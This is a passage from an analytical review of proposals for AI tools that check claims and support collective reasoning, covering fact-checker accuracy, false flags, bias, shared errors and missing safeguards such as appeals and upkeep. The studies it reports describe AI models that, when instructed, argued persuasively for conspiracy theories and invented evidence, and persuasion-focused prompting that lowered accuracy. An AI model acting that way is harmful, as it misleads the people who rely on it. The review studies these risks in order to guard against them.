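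Forethought gives no figures for this comparison, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a tool would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and each week of lost preparation would raise it by 0.02 points. The tool would be worth building if it brought transformative AI forward by less than five weeks. People who value a week of preparation differently can therefore disagree about whether to build the tool, even if they agree on how well it would work.

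Making a tool less likely to become obsolete can make it more likely to advance AI capabilities, and vice versa. A system that turns computing power into millions of forecasting questions follows the bitter lesson, but AI companies could easily use those questions to train more capable models. A prompt written for one ministry adds almost nothing to AI capabilities, but the next model will probably make it unnecessary. Sycophancy tests are among the few proposals that largely avoid both problems, because better models will still need testing and training a model to pass the tests mostly makes it less sycophantic.

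## Whether AI can be trusted to judge claims

Unlike a forecast, a misleading newspaper column cannot be scored against a later event, so fact-checking tools, automatic notes and reliability scores rely on an AI system's judgment and on people with opposed views accepting it. These tools work only if the judgment is accurate, people believe it when it is right, and people resist it when it is wrong. Recent experiments show that people believe correct verdicts but often follow wrong ones just as readily, so the tools' value depends heavily on the AI system's accuracy.

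### How often the verdicts are right

AI systems judge claims much better when they can find an answer that someone has already published. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated on a six-step scale. Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Extra reasoning barely helped, and web search helped moderately. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

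But those summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the improvement mostly shows that a model can look up an answer. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and a six-step scale is strict, since choosing "mostly true" instead of "true" counts as an error.

A newer model did well on a simpler task. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent ...*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one that searched left-leaning news outlets and one that searched right-leaning ones. The left-leaning bot correctly judged whether recent political headlines were true 88–91% of the time and the right-leaning bot 80–91%, depending on the type of headline and the experiment. Here too, the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, which both bots had to cite where possible.

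Two smaller tests used claims too recent for the model to have memorised. A purpose-built checker in *CAAFC* (2026) got 91% of 196 such claims right. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of Chinese fact-checking, GPT-4o got 78% right on 70 claims from before its training ended and 71% on 70 later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People who used both GPT-4o and web search scored 77–87% on the later claims, depending on their education.

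AI checkers need to search because facts change. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training. Without searching, GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 24 of 103 open questions correctly. Even when models find the right page, they sometimes misreport what it says. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the newest models from four leading companies had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a document they were given. GPT-4.1, released 18 months earlier, had an error rate of 5.6%, so newer models aren't necessarily better checkers.

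Even professionals often disagree about disputed posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes a study by Thomas Renault and colleagues in which three fact-checkers rated 188 posts from X. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3, a version of X's AI assistant, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. By this measure, Grok did about as well as another professional would have, but it is hard to say what "90% accurate" would mean for posts like these.

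### AI-written notes on X

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports the best field test of AI-written Community Notes, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The test compared 1,614 notes written by an AI system with 1,332 written by humans on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language.

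X nevertheless displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, but the difference in how many would qualify for display could have been due to chance.

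Helpfulness is also different from accuracy. Raters who found fault with a note called it incorrect about 24% of the time for AI notes and 23% for human notes, which suggests similar accuracy. The AI notes' clearest weakness was that these raters were more likely to call them unnecessary (37%, against 26% for human notes), often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. A fact-checker that scans the whole web would have to process far more jokes and opinions than one limited to posts users have already flagged.

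### What a 90% accurate checker would flag

If 5% of the sentences people read are misleading, and a checker correctly judges 90% of misleading sentences and 90% of fair ones, about two thirds of the sentences it flags as misleading will be fair. Out of 10,000 sentences, it will flag 450 of the 500 misleading ones and 950 of the 9,500 fair ones.

The same checker does much better on posts that people already doubt. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026 in which users asked whether a post was true. Among the posts that received a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true. If that is roughly right, the results look like this:

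| What it checks | Misleading items in 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence | 500 | 450 | 950 | 68% |
| Posts that users doubt | 4,860 | 4,374 | 514 | 11% |

A checker could be accurate enough to answer questions but far too inaccurate to underline sentences automatically. For nine in ten of its automatic flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one fair sentence in 190, even if it caught 90% of the misleading ones. Forethought's rhetoric highlighting would have to meet a similar standard, but a fact-tracer that people use on request could be useful much sooner.

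Checkers that answer questions can also confirm that a doubted post is true. Community Notes can't do this, because X doesn't display notes that call a post accurate. Volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's collection.

### People follow wrong verdicts too

He and colleagues asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discuss them with a chatbot, and rate them again. The average changes in trust were:

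| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the bot wrongly called a true headline false, it did about as much harm as it did good by correctly calling one true. People resisted more when it called a false headline true. The researchers didn't randomize which verdicts were wrong, so the errors may have fallen on headlines that people also found harder to judge.

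These figures make the false flags in the earlier example more worrying. If flagging a sentence had the same effect as a "false" verdict on a headline, the 950 wrong flags would, in total, reduce trust in fair sentences about 2.6 times as much as the 450 correct flags would reduce trust in misleading ones.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an early experiment that found ChatGPT's fact-checks could make people worse at judging headlines. Models have become more accurate since then, but it isn't clear that people have become better at spotting the models' errors.

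Conversations can also change more firmly held beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Participants who suspected a conspiracy talked to an AI system that argued against it. On a 100-point scale, their belief fell by about 7 points compared with people who discussed something unrelated, and about 6 points compared with people who read a list of facts. The effect did not differ reliably between political parties.

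Evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Two months later, participants in the Trump experiment who had talked to the debunking AI were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later shooting, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

An AI system can raise belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it can lower it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when told to argue against it. The ordinary version had similar effects. Participants thought the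 misleading AI argued better than the honest one and was no more biased.

A later correction reduced belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But a correction helps only if someone knows that the AI was wrong.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied whether people learn to ignore a bad AI adviser. Participants answered puzzles about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

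Like the people who got no feedback, users of a fact-checker usually don't learn whether its answers were right. Someone who asks whether a third of Norland's AI companies left, for example, will rarely find out later from a better source. Published track records might replace some of this feedback, but the experiments tested immediate corrections to people's own answers.

### Whether persuasive models are less accurate

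Training a fact-checker to change people's minds may make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that 81% were accurate.

Telling a model to provide plenty of facts and evidence made it about 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, but also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale than one from August 2024, but about 13 percentage points less accurate.

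The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. A model can therefore be both accurate and persuasive, but a developer who rewards it only for changing people's minds has little protection against false claims.

When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for conspiracies raised belief in them by 4.6 points, about two thirds less than without the instruction. Its arguments against conspiracies lowered belief by 11.0 points, about the same as before.

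### Political bias

Web search can bring political bias into a checker. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sites their search-enabled models cited leaned strongly liberal, as measured by who shared them on Twitter. In a study by He and colleagues, a right-leaning bot recognised fewer true headlines than a left-leaning one that used the same model.

People also have to believe that a model is fair. A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought some of the proposed tools depended on people trusting AI models not to be subtly biased. The authors replied that some tools might have to wait for more trusted models, but that they expected to fix problems as they appeared, with help from tests of bias and sycophancy. The reader agreed that such tests were important, but worried that half the public might see even a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing. The reader therefore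 suggested building a separate model whose training data anyone could inspect.

The experiments are fairly reassuring about perceived bias. In He and colleagues' study, people usually noticed which way a bot leaned but followed it anyway. A bot whose politics were far from the reader's was less convincing mainly when it confirmed true headlines that were also far from the reader's politics. Real bias is more worrying because people don't discount it much.

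Evaluations can catch some of this bias. A tester who compared a checker's error rates on claims that help each party would have noticed the gap between the two bots. Counting false statements would miss a system that misleads people with carefully chosen truths. In the quarter of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI still raised belief in conspiracies by about 11 points, or 5 when it was told to be truthful. Testing what users know afterwards would be better at catching such a system.

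The lists also respond to doubts about AI's judgment by proposing that tools show their reasoning, but this protected users less than one might hope in a study by He and colleagues. Participants could open a panel showing the bot's searches, and coloured badges marked each source's politics, but they still followed wrong verdicts. Transparency is probably more useful to auditors, who have time to check the sources. However, many current answers give them little to check. Only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link.

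### Errors that several tools share

Most automated checkers return one model's judgment, according to *GauntletScore*, so ten products built on the same model may repeat the same mistake. Community Notes on X already relies heavily on one family of models, Grok. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. That writer uses versions of Grok to draft notes and reject weak drafts. In Li and Bakker's study, 2.6% of the human-written notes also cited Grok as a source.

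The verifiers of different politics that Finnveden proposed in his August 2024 list for Forethought would help much more if their errors were independent. Suppose a tool flags one of the earlier 10,000 sentences only when two 90% accurate checkers agree:

| Errors the two checkers share | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 450 | 950 | 68% |
| Half | 425 | 475 | 53% |
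| Only as many as chance would produce | 405 | 95 | 19% |

Bots with different political slants can still make the same errors. The two bots in the study by He and colleagues searched different newspapers, but both were GPT-5.1, so a misunderstanding in the model could affect both.

Agreement between AI checkers doesn't show how accurate they are. When Wack and Warren asked a model from the AI search company Perplexity to judge a sample of Grok's cases, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding cases it couldn't resolve. Two checkers would agree 82% of the time if each were 90% accurate and their errors were independent, or if each were 80% accurate and they shared just over half their errors. Researchers need to test checkers on claims with known answers to tell these possibilities apart.

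### Control by whoever runs the system

Whoever runs a popular checker can change what it tells people by rewriting its instructions. In the last experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, AI models were told to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build in some resistance to misuse, but a developer that wants to mislead people could leave it out.

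On X, one company owns the platform, the assistant and the largest AI note writer. Miller and colleagues point to several safeguards: the writer's code is public, the writer uses the same interface as outside writers, and volunteers decide which notes appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposed AI-written notes, also left all rating to people.

These limit the company's control, though volunteers can choose only among the notes they see. X also trains the writer on what raters have found helpful, which rewards approval more directly than truth.

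Agreeing on methods before anyone knows the verdicts could make later manipulation easier to spot, but none of these experiments tests that idea. Community Notes comes closest, because X applies a public formula to every note. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be correct, which is some evidence that the notes the formula selects are accurate. However, 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one.

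People may already be choosing general-purpose assistants along party lines. Renault and colleagues found that the people asking Grok to check posts leaned Republican, while those asking Perplexity leaned Democratic. People would find it harder to agree to trust either assistant's verdicts now than before the assistants gained partisan reputations.

### Keeping out unwelcome truths

Finnveden worried about AI assistants that shield people from views they dislike. In his January 2024 list for Forethought, he warned that communities might press their members to use such assistants, even if nobody described shielding as the purpose.

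People prefer checkers from their own side. When He and colleagues offered a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Both bots still corrected many of their users' mistakes. Correct verdicts changed trust in headlines at least as much when people chose their bot as when the researchers assigned it, although trust in false headlines fell less when the headlines suited people's politics.

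These results are encouraging about partisan fact-checkers, but both bots had instructions to consult professional fact-checking sites. An assistant designed to keep its user comfortable would not have those instructions. The experiments also lasted only minutes, whereas a filter would do most of its harm over months, by hiding claims the user never thought to ask about.

### Evidence that would justify wide use

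The current evidence supports tools that answer questions about doubtful claims and show their sources, and AI-written notes that people must approve. It doesn't yet support automatic warnings across the web or public reliability scores for individuals. Four kinds of evidence would change that:

1. **Accuracy on fresh claims.** Testers should take sentences from the sites where the tool will run, before any fact-checker has covered them. Judges from both sides should agree on the answers in advance, and the tool should say "unclear" when they can't.
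2. **Very few false alarms.** A tool that wrongly flags at most one fair sentence in 190 should pass a test of about 570 fair sentences with no wrong flags. Its error rates should also be similar for claims that help each party.
3. **A measure of shared errors.** Several checkers should judge the same sentences, so that testers can see whether a second opinion adds anything.
4. **Better-informed users.** In a trial lasting months, a random half of the participants would get the tool and choose their own settings. Researchers would then test everyone's knowledge, including on claims the tool got wrong.

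The last requirement is the most important and the most expensive. Work on the first three could start soon on X, which publishes its notes and ratings and lets outsiders run their own AI writers, as Li and Bakker did.

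## What none of the lists proposes

The lists describe many tools in detail but give much less detail about what those tools need besides good software. An accurate and trusted tool can still fail if the officials who receive its forecasts never agreed to act on them, or if its only engineer leaves when the grant ends.

### A test for omissions

Every list leaves out almost everything, so an absence matters only if the list's own argument needs the missing idea. An idea counts as an omission here if it meets three conditions:

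1. It serves the lists' stated aims.
2. It is specific enough for someone to build or fund.
3. No list includes it as a named project, which would earn a filled circle in the earlier table of ideas. A passing mention doesn't rule it out.

The third condition covers the main text of Finnveden's two lists, the hackathon document, the 80,000 Hours profile, Coefficient Giving's request, and Forethought's articles on collective epistemics, strategic awareness and coordination. It covers only the projects named in Gooen's two posts, Todd's pitch, and Forethought's 2025 list and *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools*, so one of those texts may mention an idea in passing.

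| Candidate | Nearest proposal on the lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that measure an institution's decisions | An AI arbitrator working alongside a real arbitration (Forethought) | Passes |
| A promise to act when a forecast crosses a threshold | Arbitration rulings that release money automatically (Forethought) | Passes |
| Conditions for stopping a project | Advice to be ready to change direction (80,000 Hours) | Passes |
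| Appeals for people wrongly flagged | A right of rebuttal for institutions under AI oversight (Forethought) | Passes narrowly |
| Upkeep after a grant ends | A permanent government agency for AI advice (Finnveden, for Forethought) | Passes |
| Tools for other languages and private messages | Notes that take account of each site's readers (Forethought) | Passes |
| Production of new evidence | Rewards for useful information (*Hackathon categories*) | Fails |

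Gathering new evidence doesn't count as a gap because several lists include a version of it. Forethought's 2025 list has monitoring for pandemic pathogens, and Goldhaber's "VoI Forecasting" rewards people for supplying facts that an AI forecaster lacks. None of the lists proposes paying for reporters or official statistics, but almost any idea would count as a gap if someone described it narrowly enough.

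That narrower gap matters in the Norland example. Every tool that checks the columnist's claim traces it to a single industry survey of companies' plans. None can establish how many companies left, because nobody has counted.

### Trials that measure decisions

The experiments the lists propose would mostly measure what people believe. Coefficient Giving wanted to know how much better informed people are after using an AI system, and Finnveden's January 2024 list for Forethought calls for tests of whether reasoning tools help people answer difficult questions. Those results wouldn't show whether the tools change decisions, because a minister can learn a great deal about safety tests and still decide the same way.

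Forethought's article on coordination comes closest to measuring decisions. It suggests giving an AI arbitrator all the information in a real dispute and letting it reach its own conclusion, while the ordinary process settles the case. This would show how often the AI agrees with human arbitrators, but not whether people decide better with its help.

A small change would turn this into a trial of decisions. For example, an office that rules on benefit claims could show officials the AI's conclusion before they rule on a random half of the claims. Researchers would compare how many rulings in each half a tribunal overturned on appeal. With 200 claims in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share overturned from 20% to 10%.

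Such offices make many similar rulings, so researchers could gather cases quickly. The results might not apply to a rare decision about advanced AI, and the grantmaking trial described earlier has the same weakness. But the results would still test a step in the lists' argument that can't be tested by measuring accuracy again.

### Agreeing in advance to act

Finnveden's "veil of ignorance" argument is that people should agree on a method before they know its verdicts. No list proposes that an institution also decide in advance what it will do about a verdict. For example, a ministry could promise to start emergency inspections of AI companies if the forecast chance of a serious accident within a year rises above 10%.

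The ministry could work out the threshold from the costs. If the inspections cost $10 million and halve the chance of an accident that would cost $200 million, they break even at a risk of 10%, where they prevent an average loss of $10 million (0.05 × $200 million), and are worth it at any higher risk.

Settling this beforehand would save time in an emergency, when officials might otherwise argue about whether 10% is a lot. It would also protect them afterwards, because officials who act on a well-calibrated 10% forecast will usually look as if they overreacted. Nine times out of ten, there would have been no accident even if nobody had acted.

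The promise can defeat itself if the question is badly worded. Suppose the risk is 12% without inspections. A forecaster who expects inspections will say 6%, which is below the threshold, so the ministry won't inspect and the risk will stay at 12%. The ministry should ask for the chance of an accident if it doesn't inspect, although nobody can then score the forecasts that lead to inspections. Forethought expects forecasts that affect their own outcomes to become a serious problem only when people trust AI forecasters very highly, but a formal trigger would create the problem at once. It would also give companies that dislike inspections a reason to mislead the forecaster, so the ministry should be able to override the trigger if it publishes its reasons.

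Humanitarian agencies such as the Red Cross already do something similar, releasing money before some floods when a forecast crosses an agreed threshold. Several AI developers have also promised extra safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, though they rely on test results instead of forecasts. In Forethought's arbitration proposal, the parties agree in advance that a ruling will release money automatically, but the ruling is about something that has already happened.

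A stopping rule is the same kind of promise, made by the people who build or fund a tool. Forethought describes its guess that tools for strategic awareness will do more good than harm as "a judgement call that's worth revisiting", but doesn't say what finding would change that judgement. *Hackathon categories* gives reasons not to start a sycophancy test, but no reasons to abandon one later.

The makers of a rhetoric highlighter could promise to switch off automatic warnings if an outside auditor finds that more than 20 of 100 randomly chosen warnings are wrong. A tool with 10% of its warnings wrong would almost never fail this audit, while one with 30% wrong would fail about 98% of the time. The makers should set the rule before release, since their jobs may later depend on the tool. Forethought warns that a tool that wins early trust can be hard to displace, even if it doesn't deserve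 that trust.

### Appeals for people wrongly flagged

Suppose a local reporter in Norland discovers that one AI company really has left, and publishes the story first. A fact-checker finds no other source and marks the story as unsupported. This mistake is especially likely with original reporting, because a checker that compares claims with published sources has nothing to compare it with. The reporter has a copy of the company's closure notice and needs somewhere to send it.

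The lists contain several pieces of an appeal process. Forethought would let people object to individual links in its provenance databases, and it recommends that reliability ratings use a method outsiders can audit. In its coordination article, institutions that an AI overseer wrongly accuses could submit more data. People who lose an AI arbitration could pay a small fee for a second look, then a larger fee for human auditors, and could finally go to court.

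However, the reporter never agreed to take part, as people in an arbitration do. An appeal against a flag should therefore be free, and someone other than the tool's maker should decide it. If the appeal succeeds, a correction should reach the readers who saw the flag. No list proposes a project that combines these features.

Appeals matter because Forethought's case for these tools depends on honesty being the better policy. In the earlier example, false alarms made lying the better choice, since an honest speaker lost 0.6 points on average and a misleading one lost 0.5. If appeals fully clear 80% of the honest speakers who are flagged and 10% of the misleading ones, the average losses become 0.12 and 0.35 points, and honesty is the better choice again. But if corrections undo only half the damage, the honest speaker's loss rises to 0.36, and most of the advantage disappears.

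X already lets people request further review of a Community Note on their own post. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires many online platforms to let users contest moderation decisions, and it provides for outside bodies to hear disputes. A browser extension that annotates other people's websites may well fall outside those rules, so any appeal process would probably be voluntary.

### Someone to look after the tools

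Coefficient Giving planned to fund projects for between six months and two years. In a January 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden points out that institutions can take a long time to earn trust, and suggests starting now on any that need to be trusted many years from now. A tool that closes after two years can't earn trust over that long a period. Gooen's institute shows how easily a working tool can end up with no one to improve it.

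One remedy would be an organisation that takes over useful tools when their grants end. It would pay for hosting, connect each tool to newer models, repeat the accuracy tests after every change, and handle appeals. If this cost $150,000 a year for one tool, it would take a $3.75 million endowment earning 4% after inflation to fund it. That is several times the upper end of what Coefficient Giving expected a typical grant to be. The organisation would have to choose a few tools, share engineers between them, and set rules for when to stop running the rest.

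Ownership matters as well as money. Forethought worries that someone with an agenda could build a tool that looks neutral and use it to manipulate people. Buying a fact-checker that millions of people already trust would be quicker than building one. The organisation could prevent such a purchase by holding the tool's name and user data under terms that forbid a sale or require independent trustees to approve it.

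The Apache Software Foundation is a partial model. It gives open-source projects a lasting legal home and moves unmaintained ones into an archive called the Attic. The government agency Finnveden proposes would also last, but it would advise legislators rather than look after other people's tools. He suggests that AI companies take over forecasting work, which would solve the shortage of money but leave the companies in control.

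### Other languages and private messages

The proposals for collective epistemics are mostly about public text, and their examples are in English. A false claim about safety tests may spread through family group chats in Hindi or Portuguese. No browser extension would detect it there, and if the chats are end-to-end encrypted, the company that runs the app can't read them either.

A fact-checking account inside a messaging app could help people who doubt a message they receive. They would forward it to the account and get an answer in the same language, with local sources. The service would receive only the forwarded message, so the rest of the conversation would stay private. In Taiwan, the volunteer project Cofacts has offered this on the messaging app LINE for years.

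Neither Forethought nor 80,000 Hours proposes a project to make coordination and decision-making tools work across languages, though the lists' own argument gives reasons to care about this. If two countries are racing to build advanced AI, making only one of them better informed may not be enough to slow the race. Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business, and 80,000 Hours wants decision-making tools in enough hands that no group gains a dangerous advantage.

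Current models translate well, which makes the task easier than it was, but it still requires local records and people to rate notes. In R Street's data, X displayed one AI-written note for about every 304 ratings. At that rate, a language community that supplied 3,000 ratings a month would get about ten notes a month.

Checking claims is also less likely to encourage honesty in private messages. A politician may fear a public correction, but someone who forwards a rumour to relatives has little reputation at stake. A fact-checking account would help people who ask about a rumour, but would do much less to discourage others from spreading it.

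### What outsiders include

Two agendas with different starting points contain ideas that could be added to the lists. *Limited Tools for Improving Individual, Social and Societal Epistemics* is a short description of a research gap, focused mainly on misinformation on social media. It shares several ideas with the project lists, including community notes, knowledge databases and carefully controlled sharing of sensitive information. It also includes protection from scams, central monitoring of misinformation trends, market rewards for accurate fact-checking, and identity checks that protect privacy.

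Identity checks also meet the test for omissions. They would let a notes system confirm that each rater is one real person without learning that person's name. In Li and Bakker's study, the typical AI-written note had only 22 ratings, so a few dozen fake accounts with convincing histories, some posing as left-leaning and some as right-leaning, could make a false note appear to have support from both sides. Finnveden's January 2024 list for Forethought comes close, since he wants people to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI and mentions watermarks for AI content, but watermarks wouldn't stop one person from rating the same note from many accounts.

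Scam protection is less relevant to catastrophic risk, but it could help with adoption. Many people who would never install a fact-checker might install a scam filter, and its makers could later add other warnings.

The second agenda starts from free expression. *Project Grants, AI and Truth-Seeking* offers $1 million in cash and computing power from the Cosmos Institute and FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, for AI projects that promote open inquiry. Most grants are between $1,000 and $10,000, and recipients have 90 days to build a working prototype. At those sizes, the $1 million could support 100 to 1,000 projects, whereas Coefficient Giving's full $10 million would have supported 10 to 100 projects of its typical size.

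Dividing the money into such small amounts is a good way to find ideas from people the list writers have never met. But it makes upkeep harder, since most of these prototypes will need new funding after three months. Neither agenda mentions trials of decisions or appeals, though both are so brief that the omission doesn't mean much.

### Innocent explanations

Most of the omissions probably reflect who the lists were for. Forethought addressed its 2026 series to "builders and makers" and called its proposals early sketches. A programmer can build a forecasting tool in a weekend but can't make a ministry promise to act on its forecasts. The hackathon document said that completely different ideas might be even better, and Finnveden called his January 2024 list "very incomplete".

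The lists may also omit some of this work because it belongs to other fields. Economists know how to run field trials, and lawyers know how to design appeals. 80,000 Hours recommends helping institutions fit the tools into their existing decisions and teaching their staff to use them, which is where trials and promises to act would begin. These explanations are a good defence of the lists, but the missing work is still needed, and specialists in other fields may not know that.

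The defence is weakest for Coefficient Giving. It funded projects rather than building them, and it judged proposals partly by how much they could improve high-stakes decisions. In its published criteria, it asked applicants to explain how a project would improve those decisions, but not how they would check whether it had, or who would run the tool after the funding ended. Adding those two questions would have taken almost no effort.
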